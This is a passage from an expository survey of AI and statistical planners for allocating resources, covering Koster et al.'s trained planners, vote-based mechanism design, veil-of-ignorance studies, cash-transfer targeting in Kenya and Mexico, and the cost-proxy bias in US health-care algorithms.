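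The planner's reward did not depend on who got what, but Koster and colleagues chose a type of network that has to make equal offers in the first round and treat two players with the same history alike. The planner therefore could not single out one player at the start and give that player everything. Some of the equality in the results may come from this restriction rather than from the pursuit of a large total.

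The first experiment with new participants had 160 groups, 40 for each rule.

| Planner | Total surplus | Gini of players' surplus | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | Highest of the fixed rules | Just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Trained | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 55% |

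The last figure is probably 55% of all 40 games, which is 22 games. The paper's wording could also mean 55% of the 26 games that lasted, but that would be 14.3 games, which is not a whole number.

The Gini coefficient is lowest under the equal and mixed rules because the pool usually collapsed and nobody earned much. It is fairer to compare the trained planner with the proportional rule, which kept the pool going about as often but always lost at least one player. Among the games that lasted, a higher surplus went with more inequality under the proportional rule and less under the trained planner.

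The virtual players predicted these results closely. They also predicted the results of a rule not in their training data, which is better evidence that they accurately modeled how people play.

### Why the planner shared

Koster and colleagues explain the result largely by the exclusion of players. Players who receive nothing can't return anything, so a planner that shuts them out loses whatever they would have contributed. The trained planner cut off players who returned too little, but typically for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which tended to bring them back.

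The planner was also stricter when the pool was low. A simple calculation shows why this helps the total. Suppose a player always returns the same share ρ of what they get, and an extra unit in the pool would add V units to the surplus of later rounds. Giving that player one more unit then adds

(1 − ρ) + 1.4 × ρ × V

The first part is what the player keeps now, and the second is what their return is worth later. When the pool is low, V is high because an extra unit can grow for several rounds. If V is 2, a unit given to a player who returns 90% is worth 2.6, and a unit given to one who returns 50% is worth 1.9. When the pool is about to overflow, V is zero because extra returns are wasted. A unit is then worth 0.1 with the generous player and 0.5 with the selfish one. So a planner that maximizes only the total has reason to favor generous players while the pool is filling and to be lenient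 with selfish ones once it is full. The calculation leaves out that real players change how much they return in response to their offers.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports a direct test in which the planner received false information about the pool while it allocated to virtual players. Its offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule when the figure it received was 90% too low, and more equal when the figure was too high.

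The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behavior. It uses the same formula as the fixed rules but sets w to (R/200)^22. With 150 units in the pool, the rule is almost purely proportional. It divides about a tenth of the pool equally at 180 units, about a third at 190, and all of it at 200. In simulations, rules that became generous much earlier did worse, because players who returned to a small pool got too little to take part properly. In a second experiment with people, the simple rule produced about as much surplus as the trained planner, with a lower Gini coefficient.

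Exclusion can't fully explain the result, because the pool doesn't need four contributors. If one player received all 200 units and returned 143, that player could keep 57 every round, the same total as four players could keep together. The two outcomes would score equally under the objective. The difference came from how people behave when they are alone. In the 2024 version's simulations, a lone player returned more than necessary. For example, someone who returns 180 of 200 units keeps only 20, and 52 of the 252 units that come back don't fit in the pool. Four active players returned too little under the fixed rules, and about the right amount under the trained planner and the simple rule. Including everyone raised the total because it brought these players' returns closer to the best level, which might not happen with other players.

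### When sharing stops paying

The planner promoted equality only as a way to raise the total. If lone players learned to return exactly 143 units, bringing back players who had dropped out would not raise the total, and the planner could leave them out for good.

If players differed in productivity, the planner could even have a reason to exclude people. In the experiment, everyone's returns grow by 40%. If one player's returns grew by 80%, that player could return 111 units to refill the pool and keep 89. No division among all four players could sustain as large a total, so a planner that maximized the total would give that player everything, which is the same choice as giving all ten machine-hours to A.

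*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* reports a related experiment with people, in which pairs of players with equal or unequal endowments and productivity decided how much to contribute to a joint fund. Players contributed about 70% of their endowments when they were equal in both respects, and about the same when the more productive player also had the larger endowment. This second arrangement, which the study calls aligned inequality, generated the largest surplus. Since contribution rates were similar, the likely reason is that the more productive player had more to contribute. When the less productive player had the larger endowment, contributions fell to about 55%. A planner that maximized surplus in this game would choose unequal endowments, with the larger one going to the more productive player.

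In the last round, a return is worth nothing to the planner, so V is zero and the total is highest if the most selfish players get the most. Similarly, a planner with a short contract, or one whose designers reward it for this quarter's total, gains little by investing in someone who will contribute next year.

A planner that maximizes the total has reason to prevent exclusion only if exclusion lowers the total and can still be avoided. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) simulates people who belong to several overlapping resource pools. Anyone whose resources fall below the amount needed to take part can never contribute again, while those who still contribute keep getting richer. A planner that looks ahead therefore has reason to keep people above that amount, but giving a little to someone who has already fallen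 below it doesn't raise the total. Dividing each pool equally among its members doesn't guarantee equality across the whole network.

Even when sharing raises the surplus, it does so only up to a point. After the second experiment, the researchers trained new virtual players on the larger set of games, and then a new planner. In a third experiment, with 80 groups for each, this planner produced a higher surplus than the simple rule but also more inequality. In simulations in the 2024 version, the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the planner's reward. As they raised the penalty, the Gini coefficient and the surplus both fell. The original planner had evidently already achieved most of the equality that was possible without lowering the surplus.

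Players clearly preferred the simple rule to the planner that earned them more. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. This is a reason not to judge a planner by its total alone, but the comparison was not quite even, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but described only the goal of the trained planner. Players may have preferred the simple rule partly because it was explained to them.

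### A planner trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had earlier trained a planner for a different objective, winning players' votes, so that players rather than researchers would decide what counts as a good division.

Their game also has four players, but each receives new coins in every round, whatever the planner does. One player gets 10 coins, and the other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Players choose how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60%, and the planner divides the result. The planner can't shut anyone out, so it doesn't need to keep people solvent, but it has to account for the risk that they will stop contributing if they don't like their share.

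The trained planner competed with three rules that the researchers named after political philosophies. If the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and the richest contributes 5 while the others contribute everything, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | What decides a player's payout | Richer player, for 5 coins | Each poorer player, for 2 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, since everyone gets the same | 4.4 | 4.4 |
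| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under strict equality, contributions declined from round to round, as they usually do in such games. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards effort relative to means, but in this example the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets back half. Under this rule, richer players contributed less when the others were poorer, which left less for everybody.

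To train the planner, the researchers again built virtual players from human data, this time with votes as well as contributions. In pilot games, people's votes had depended mostly on their payout divided by the coins they started with, so each virtual player voted, with some randomness, for the rule that gave it the higher ratio. This amounts to a set of welfare weights, because one more coin does five times as much to win over a player who starts with 2 coins as an equally undecided player who starts with 10. The designers took these weights from how people voted rather than choosing them on ethical grounds, but the weights still led the planner to favor players who started with less.

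The planner learned a rule close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contributed less than about half of their coins got back almost nothing. The rule offset much of the difference in starting wealth while giving the richer player a strong reason to contribute.

In the main experiments, new groups played ten rounds under the trained planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order. They then voted on which rule to use for a final set of paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. The table also splits the votes by starting wealth, using the counts Koster and Balaguer give for groups whose players started with unequal wealth.

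| Rival | Votes for the trained planner, all groups | Richer players, unequal groups | Poorer players, unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 44% | 72% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | About 20% | About 75% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Planner trained on selfish simulated players | 57.2% | 71% | 56% |

Poorer players, who had three of every four votes, gave the trained planner its wins over the egalitarian and libertarian rules. About four in five richer players preferred the libertarian rule. The planner's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small and disappeared in the most unequal groups.

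The planner in the last row of the table had the same objective but trained with simulated players that had learned to maximize their own earnings, rather than with imitations of people. It paid nearly everything to the three poorer players. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and most of the poorer players voted against the planner even though it favored them. A planner trained only with simulated workers could make the same mistake when setting a tax.

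The researchers also trained 61 former players to divide the fund as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In new groups, 62.4% of players preferred the AI's rule to the human referees' decisions. The referees had tended to give poorer players too little credit for contributing a large part of what they had.

### Whether votes make it democratic

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this democracy. In their view, the project is experimental economics combined with machine learning, and finding the most popular policy is only one part of democratic government. They draw on Joseph Schumpeter, who emphasized competition between leaders who must then govern, and Robert Dahl, who emphasized the many organizations that represent different parts of the public. They also draw on Jürgen Habermas and other deliberative theorists,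 who think that citizens should exchange arguments and may change their minds as they do. An algorithm that adds up existing preferences includes none of these processes. Sætra and colleagues also fear that the label will make technocratic government look more legitimate than it is, and that power will pass to the companies with the data and computers.

The objection doesn't dispute that people preferred the planner's rule, but it does affect what one may conclude from that preference. Players chose between two options that someone else had given them. They couldn't talk, propose a rule of their own or hear why the richest among them felt cheated. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), who include several members of the original team, largely accept the criticism in a later review, *Deep mechanism design*. They write that training on votes offers "only a limited version of democracy" and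 hope that language models will help people deliberate. The original paper also rejects government by AI and presents the method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to consider.

A more specific danger is that the majority will exploit the minority. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less serious here because the poor usually outnumber the rich. They did in every unequal group, so the experiment can't show what would happen to a poor minority. The planner protects the badly off as a means of winning votes, which is again instrumental equality, but with votes as the goal instead of surplus. The researchers suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, similar to those many countries have in law. These would work as a side constraint.

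### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

Votes also reflect self-interest, since voters know whether they are rich or poor. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this influence in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. In John Rawls's thought experiment of the veil of ignorance, people choose principles for their society before they know their position in it. Rawls argued that they would protect the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose whatever produced the most overall.

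The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Participants chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow, which was either to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible. Under the second principle, the assistant worked in the dense fields, where an hour of help yields more, so it helped the players who already had the most. Some participants knew their field when they chose the principle, and others learned it only afterward.

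Participants behind the veil didn't know their field and had an equal chance of each position, so someone who wanted only a large bonus and didn't mind risk would choose the larger total. Most of these participants chose to help the worst-off instead. Compared with knowing one's position, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 9.3 in the first study, 2.6 in the second, and 2.2 in the third, where people controlled a figure on screen in real time. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise a 50% share to 72%.

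Weidinger and colleagues then assigned people to a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Among people in the second study whose original principle would now cost them money, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. For people who had chosen the larger total, the figures were 29% and 33%, respectively. Helping the worst-off was therefore the more stable choice when made behind the veil, although the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping their principle.

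Participants' explanations suggest that they were thinking more about fairness than insurance against bad luck. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for even less. But people explained their choice after making it, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally describe that as fair.

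The wording of the principles mattered too. In the fifth study, participants saw the same charts of who would get what, but the labels were only "Principle A" and "Principle B." The veil then had no statistically significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a description in words to reason about a moral principle. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may instead hint at the right answer. The studies can't separate these explanations, but both imply that a designer could influence which objective the public chooses by changing how the options are worded.

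In every study, the other three players were computer programs, but participants believed they were playing with people in all but the fourth. Even when participants knew the truth, the veil made them more likely to help the worst-off, which is odd if they were motivated by concern for other people. They may have been following a habit that people apply to anything that looks like a group.

Participants also had to choose between two extremes. Some earlier veil of ignorance experiments, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with a high total, like the rule that gave B 3 units and A the rest. Participants who rejected maximizing the total alone may have wanted only a guaranteed minimum, so the result doesn't show how much output people would give up for equality.

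### From online games to economies

The common-pool results held up when people had more practice. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their surplus grew from one game to the next under the retrained planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions now explained that the pool would last if everyone kept 29%.

These experiments are still very different from an actual economy. All the players lived in Britain or the United States, and those in the veil studies lived only in Britain. A unit in the common-pool game was worth less than a penny. The planner had exact data on what each person returned, while a government can't see most of what people contribute to one another, such as unpaid care. A planner that withholds resources from people who seem to return nothing could easily penalize a parent at home with a small child. Missing an offer for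 five rounds of a game is a minor annoyance, but someone who goes five months without income can lose their home and may then be unable to contribute even if the money returns.

Tacchetti and colleagues add two technical doubts. Models that imitate people are reliable only in conditions close to those in which their data were collected, and they can miss sudden shifts in behavior, such as when enough people own a telephone that everyone else buys one. People may also act differently once they know that a planner is learning from them. For instance, a worker who expected generous offers after a short exclusion might free-ride again. The review describes the whole field as at the proof-of-concept stage.

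Economists have argued for decades about the separate question of whether equality raises the total in whole countries. Koster and colleagues note that their planner's behavior, sharing more as the pool grew, resembles a pattern Simon Kuznets proposed in 1955, in which countries become more equal as they develop. The likeness is suggestive at best, because Kuznets addressed how inequality changes as economies grow, not whether reducing it makes them grow faster.

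Studies conflict on how inequality relates to economic growth. In 1994 Alberto Alesina and Dani Rodrik, and separately Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, compared countries and found that the more unequal ones later grew more slowly. In 2000 Kristin Forbes tracked countries over time and found that growth tended to speed up in the few years after inequality rose. That same year, Robert Barro found that inequality was associated with slower growth in poor countries and faster growth in rich ones. In 2003 Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo reported that growth slowed after inequality changed in either direction, and warned that the data could not easily support a causal conclusion.

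One problem is that inequality isn't assigned to countries at random, so countries that differ in it also differ in schools, courts and history. The effect may also depend on where the inequality comes from. Poor children who can't afford school are like players shut out of the pool, while high pay for a productive inventor is closer to aligned inequality. A single coefficient for "inequality" averages over both kinds. A planner told only to maximize growth would redistribute if it relied on the 1994 estimates and might do the reverse if it relied on Forbes's.

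## Trial data on aiding the poorest or those who gain most

Trials of aid programs avoid this problem by assigning aid at random. The people who get aid and those who don't are then alike, on average, in everything else, so any later difference between them is the treatment effect. A large enough trial may also show who gains most. If the poorest gain less than others, a planner has to decide how much total gain to give up to help them.

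### Two households and one grant

Suppose a planner can give a grant to only one of two households. Household A consumes 100 and would gain 25 from the grant. Household B consumes 50 and would gain 10.

| Inequality aversion | Value of A's gain | Value of B's gain | Who gets the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 25 | 10 | A |
| 1 (logarithms) | 0.223 | 0.182 | A |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0033 | B |

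A planner that adds logarithms compares percentage gains, so it chooses A's gain of 25% over B's 20%. It switches to B when inequality aversion rises above about 1.28.

B can get the grant even if it gains less than A. With an aversion of 1, any gain above 12.5 is enough, and with an aversion of 2, any gain above 5.6. The planner therefore needs to know both how poor each household is and how much it would gain. Most antipoverty programs estimate only how poor it is. Many use a proxy means test, a score that predicts poverty from facts that are easy to check, such as a household's size and whether it owns livestock.

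### Cash transfers in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of choosing recipients, using a trial in 653 villages in Siaya County, western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in villages the researchers had chosen at random, and nothing to anyone in the others. Between 35% and 40% of households qualified, and the sum was about three quarters of what an average household spent in a year.

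A working paper with the same title, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), describes the method in detail. It covers 4,749 qualifying households, which the researchers surveyed again 9 to 31 months after the transfers were due to start. No household can both get the money and not get it, so nobody can observe a single household's treatment effect. The researchers had to predict it from 16 facts they collected beforehand, including household size, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before. They did this in five steps:

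1. Divide the households at random into five groups, and set one group aside.
2. Use the other four groups to train a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts households by a series of questions, such as whether more than four people live there. The forest predicts how much a household would consume per person without the money.
3. Train a causal forest on the same four groups. Its trees look for questions that separate households with large treatment effects from households with small ones. Among households that give the same answers, the difference between those that got the money and those that didn't is the predicted effect.
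4. Apply both forests to the group set aside. Label the half with the lowest predicted consumption "most deprived" and the half with the largest predicted gain "most impacted." A household can be in both halves or in neither.
5. Repeat until each group has had its turn, and then start again with a new random division, 150 times in all.

Setting a group aside keeps chance patterns in its households' data from influencing the forests' predictions for those same households. As a further safeguard, the researchers used the predictions only to form the two halves, then measured what households in each half actually had and gained. The table shows the results in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. In these dollars, the transfer was worth $1,871.

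| Outcome | Per person without the transfer: most deprived | Per person without the transfer: most impacted | Gain per household: most deprived | Gain per household: most impacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption | 503 | 911 | 247 | 405 |
| Assets | 53 | 336 | 154 | 188 |
| Yearly income | 170 | 323 | 79 | 94 |

The most impacted half gained 64% more consumption than the most deprived half. It was also much better off to begin with, though still poor at $911 a year, or about $2.50 a day.

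The difference in consumption is much more certain than the difference in gains. The gap of about $159 between the two halves' gains has a 95% confidence interval that runs from $268 in favor of the most impacted half to $31 in favor of the most deprived. A separate test checked whether gains could differ this much between households by chance if every household had really gained the same amount. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain the variation in consumption gains, but it could plausibly explain the variation for assets and income.

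### Large households and small ones

Household size was the best predictor of both consumption and gains. Larger households consumed more per person without the transfer and gained more from it. The researchers suggest that a household with more adults can spare one to try a risky but profitable venture. The households that gained most were also more likely to have taken out a loan in the past year and to have been refused one, which suggests that some had good uses for money but couldn't borrow enough.

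The most deprived households had three members on average and the most impacted had six, but each household got the same amount, so the gain in consumption per person was about $83 in the most deprived half and $67 in the most impacted half. A planner that counts everyone still has a reason to prefer the larger households, because each transfer reaches twice as many people. The trade-off might have been quite different if GiveDirectly had paid per person instead of per household.

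### Whom a planner would choose

If the planner had to give all the money to either the most deprived half or the most impacted half, a moderate concern for equality would make the choice close. Under logarithmic welfare, a small gain is worth roughly the gain divided by the household's consumption. Dividing each half's average gain by its average consumption gives 0.49 for the most deprived and 0.44 for the most impacted. This is only a rough guide, since each half contains a wide range of households.

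A planner can do better by picking households one at a time. The next table shows which households it would pick if it could help half of them and valued consumption. The formula can't handle the few negative predictions, so the researchers shifted all the consumption figures to make the lowest $200. This makes the levels of aversion approximate.

| Inequality aversion | Share of the most deprived half that gets the money | Share of the most impacted half that gets the money |
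|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 87% |
| 1 | 43% | 78% |
| 2 | 53% | 68% |
| 4 | 64% | 59% |

In this trial, a planner that maximizes total consumption would reach only 26% of the most deprived half of households, while a lottery would reach 50% of each half. Even a planner with an inequality aversion of 2 would give almost half of the money to households outside the most deprived half.

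Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting only by deprivation is unattractive here unless the planner is "extremely redistributive." They also tested a welfare function in which a person's weight falls by a fixed percentage with each extra dollar of consumption. For 91% of the most deprived half to be selected under this function, a dollar for someone at that half's average consumption has to count about 21 times as much as a dollar for someone at the other half's average. Few people would defend that ratio between two groups that are both very poor.

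The 2022 working paper made a stronger claim. It rejected targeting by deprivation alone even for "highly redistributive" planners, and reported that a planner with the strongest aversion to inequality tested would select only 36% of the most deprived half. In the published version, that figure is 96%. The published version keeps the main conclusion for moderate planners, but citations of the working paper for the extreme case rely on a result that has since been replaced.

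### Hunger, neighbors and prediction methods

Food security was an exception, with little conflict between the two aims. The most deprived half gained about as much as the most impacted half on an index that combined several questions about hunger, such as how many days in the past week someone had skipped a meal. Haushofer and colleagues think the index misses a conflict because it behaves like a per-person measure. In total household food consumption, the most impacted half gained about twice as much. Their reasoning is sound if a planner wants to feed as many people as possible, since a transfer that spares each member a hungry day does more good in a household of six than in a household of three, but it is less persuasive if the planner wants to reach the hungriest people first.

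Targeting other outcomes can mean choosing recipients whom neither ranking would identify. GiveDirectly's *Study* (2025) describes a randomized study in Kenya in which $1,000 transfers cut infant deaths by 48%. The drop was largest when the mother got the money in the weeks before she gave birth. A planner designed to save infants' lives would therefore select pregnant women near their due dates.

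The transfers also helped people who didn't receive one. Each dollar raised local economic activity by an estimated $2.50, partly because recipients spent money at their neighbors' businesses. This spending could mislead a planner about whom to give money to. Suppose shopkeepers gained most in the villages that got transfers. They are good people to give money to if they gained by investing their own transfers, but if they gained because their customers had more to spend, they would have done nearly as well without one. The researchers looked for such patterns among households that got no transfer, and their method couldn't reliably predict which of those households gained most. This makes the main results more credible, but it doesn't show which recipients help their neighbors most. GiveDirectly used the same roof rule everywhere, so the trial has no villages where a different kind of household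 got the money.

The overlap between the most deprived and the most impacted depended heavily on the prediction method. The causal forest put only 26% of the most deprived half among the most impacted, while ordinary linear regression, which many programs use to build their scores, put 59% there. A planner using regression would have believed that they could help the poorest with little loss to the total.

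The regression overestimated the gains. For a planner with mild inequality aversion, it selected households that it predicted would gain $816 each, but they gained $354. The households selected by the causal forest gained $443. One likely cause is that the regression predicts a household's consumption with and without the transfer, then takes the difference as the gain. If the prediction without the transfer is $100 too low, the household looks $100 poorer and also seems to gain $100 more. Errors like this make poor households appear to gain the most even when they don't.

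### What the total leaves behind

Widows made up 36% of respondents in the most deprived half but only 12% in the most impacted half. Haushofer and colleagues warn that people who face discrimination may be less able to turn money into further gains, so a planner that gives aid to those who gain most could deepen the inequality that held these people back. The widows of Siaya County may be a real example of the people Sen described as poor at converting income.

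The researchers suggest, among other things, giving cash to the households that can do most with it and working separately on whatever holds the others back. That is a good plan if a second program exists, but without one the other households get nothing.

Larger or longer-lasting aid might also change the ranking. The aid in the trial was a single payment, and the data cover less than three years in one fairly equal rural area.

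### When nobody can predict who gains

The Kenya trial was unusually large, and its confidence interval for the difference in gains still included zero. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked at five other trials to see whether planners can usually do better by predicting gains. The trials tested

- one-time grants to very poor families in India
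- job training in the United States
- small kindergarten classes in Tennessee
- acupuncture for chronic headaches
- a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery

For each trial, the researchers compared a planner that helps the people with the largest predicted treatment effects with one that helps the people at greatest risk, those with the worst predicted outcomes without help. Targeting by risk is much easier because a planner can predict risk from ordinary records that predate the program.

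People at greater risk tended to gain somewhat more in most of the trials, but in the job-training trial, risk made no difference to gains. The estimates were imprecise in every trial, and targeting by risk never beat random selection by a statistically significant margin.

The trial of class sizes was the only one in which targeting people by their predicted gains significantly outperformed targeting them by risk. In the other four, the researchers could not tell which method worked better, probably because the trials had too few people or recorded too little about them.

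Sharma and Wilder then simulated a planner with much better predictions. They ranked people by an estimate that uses each person's actual outcome, which no real planner could know in advance. Targeting by treatment effect now clearly outperformed targeting by risk in all five trials. It usually still did better when the researchers selectively removed data to imitate records from a program without random assignment. With 10% of the data removed, a planner would prefer to target by risk only if it gave a person at the 75th percentile of risk at least 26 times as much weight as a person at the 25th.

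These gains are probably overestimated. If someone's income rose for an unrelated reason, such as an inheritance, it would look as if job training had helped them. The simulated planner picks such people, and the researchers score it with the same kind of estimate, so it gets credit for income gains that training didn't cause. It would appear to do well even if training helped everyone equally. Sharma and Wilder present the simulation as showing what better data might allow, and its results are best read as an upper limit.

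A planner that can't predict gains has good reason to treat them as equal. If A and B would each gain 17.5 as far as anyone can tell, any inequality aversion above zero favors B. Not knowing the treatment effects is therefore a reason to help the poorest, but only for planners that give weight to inequality. A planner that maximizes only the total would be indifferent between A and B.

### Working backward from a program to its weights

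Trial data can also show how much weight an existing program appears to give each recipient's welfare. Suppose a program ranks B ahead of A. If B would gain 10 and A would gain 25, the ranking implies a weight on B's welfare more than 2.5 times that on A's. If the gains were reversed, B would rank first with any weight above 0.4 times A's, so B could rank first even if the program gave B's welfare less weight.

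In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997. It paid poor families about $20 a month on average if their children went to school and the family saw a doctor regularly. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. The government randomly chose 320 villages to enroll in 1998 and another 186 to wait until 2000, so researchers can estimate the program's effects.

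The researchers first use a causal forest to predict how much each household would gain in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then search for the weights that best explain the official ranking. They assume that a household's place in the ranking depends on its welfare weight multiplied by the value of its gains, plus some random error. The value of the gains includes a fixed amount for taking part, whatever the results. They used data on 6,642 households, each with at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16.

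Indigenous households gained much more from the program than comparable households and ranked 47% higher. Once the researchers accounted for the larger gains, the implied weight on indigenous households was 11.7% lower than on others, with a margin of error from about 4% to 19%. A planner who weighted all households equally would have ranked indigenous households even higher.

The implied weights favored the poor, falling by 0.14% for each 1% increase in household income. They apply to the logarithm of consumption, which already favors the poor, so the combined inequality aversion is roughly 1.14 if consumption rises in proportion to income. A peso for an indigenous household may therefore still have counted for more than a peso for another household, if the indigenous household was poor enough.

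Such weights describe a ranking, not the motives of the people who made it. Officials designed the score to identify poor households, not households that would gain a lot. They may not have known that indigenous families would gain more, in which case the low weight reflects a lack of information. In the health estimates, the best-fitting value of preventing a child's sick day was negative, which taken literally would mean the government wanted children to be ill. The margin of error also allows for a small positive value, which is a far more sensible interpretation.

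The weights also depend on what the researchers chose to include. The method values unmeasured benefits only through the fixed amount for taking part. If officials cared about something that tends to go with low income, such as poor housing, the method may count that as concern for low income. If everyone gained equally, the ranking couldn't show how much officials cared about gains.

Within these limits, the method is useful for starting an argument. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed Mexican residents in 2021 and found that most of their stated weights were close to the implied ones, though residents valued children's health and schooling far more. The researchers also calculated how the program would have ranked households if it had pursued a single goal. Maximizing school attendance alone would have favored richer households, whose attendance improved most. Maximizing consumption alone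 would have ranked indigenous households much higher and made average consumption about 2% higher than under the actual ranking. The choice of which total to maximize can therefore determine whether the money goes to richer or poorer families, even before anyone chooses a welfare weight.

### When the aim is to find the worst-off

Some programs settle the ethical question in advance by deciding to help the people in greatest need. Prediction then has only one job, which is to find them. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask when such a program should invest in better predictions and when it should just check more people. They compare the two with the prediction-access ratio:

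ratio = (increase in the share of the worst-off found by screening more people) / (increase in that share from better predictions)

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population and can screen 20% of the population. Its model explains 25% of the variation in people's outcomes. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, the agency finds about 44% of the people it is looking for. Screening 40% of the population raises this to 69%. Improving the model until it explains 45% of the variation, while still screening 20%, raises it to 54%. The gain from screening more people is about 2.4 times the gain from the better model, so the agency should screen more people unless doing so costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

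Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that small improvements in prediction matter most at the two extremes. Even a crude model is far better than none. When a model is almost perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as are in need, the last improvements catch the few people it still misses. Between these extremes, where most real systems operate, an extra percentage point of screening capacity usually finds more people in need than an extra percentage point of explained variation. This advantage is greatest when an agency can screen only a small fraction of those in need.

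They tested this on records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. Roughly 15% of the jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, screening 25% would find 56%, and screening about 40% would find three quarters. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse than the full model. An employment office could make up that loss by screening somewhat more people, and its staff could explain the rule.

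The ratio measures how many people are found, not how much they benefit. If the jobseekers at greatest risk gain little from the training on offer, finding all of them accomplishes little, and the planner must still compare need with gain. The calculation also assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an interview but not for a cash grant, because each mistake uses up money meant for someone else.

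Sometimes a planner doesn't need predictions about individuals. In 2024, Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt studied this with a mathematical model in which people belong to larger units, such as schools, hospitals or neighborhoods. They found that predicting individual need works better than choosing the neediest units only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

In a hypothetical example, two schools have 100 students each, and 100 of the 200 students are at risk of dropping out. A tutoring program can either choose students at random, starting with the school that has more at risk, or pay for a perfect prediction of who is at risk. The prediction costs the same as 25 tutoring places.

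| Budget | 90 at risk in one school, 10 in the other | 50 at risk in each school |
|---|---|---|
| 30 places | 27 reached without prediction, 5 with it | 15 reached without prediction, 5 with it |
| 100 places | 90 reached without prediction, 75 with it | 50 reached without prediction, 75 with it |

When the budget is small, prediction uses up the money for most of the places. When schools are very unequal, almost every student in the needier school is at risk, so predicting individual risk adds little. Prediction is worthwhile only when the program has money to spare and a student's school is no guide to the student's risk. PROGRESA's designers used both approaches, first choosing poor communities with an index and then ranking the households within them.

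## Deployed systems whose objective decided who bore the cost

A program that ranks people by need can exclude many of the people its designers want to help if it measures need poorly. This happened in American health care when software ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give extra attention to patients with complex needs. They often choose patients with software that predicts each person's future medical costs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared one such system's scores with how ill the patients were, and found that the scores understated the needs of Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) traces the error to past spending. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so predicted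 spending made them look healthier than they were.

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care a year. One gets all of it, but the other has worse insurance, lives far from a clinic, and gets only $6,000 worth. A program that enrolls people with predicted costs above $8,000 accepts the first patient and rejects the second. Someone who faces the same barriers as the second patient would need more than $13,300 of care to get in. The program needs data on illness, because the second patient really will cost only $6,000 and a more accurate cost forecast would still lead to rejection.

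Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes this increase to replacing the proxy. The researchers later developed a corrected algorithm, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate. They warned that their findings came from one algorithm at one medical center and might not apply elsewhere.

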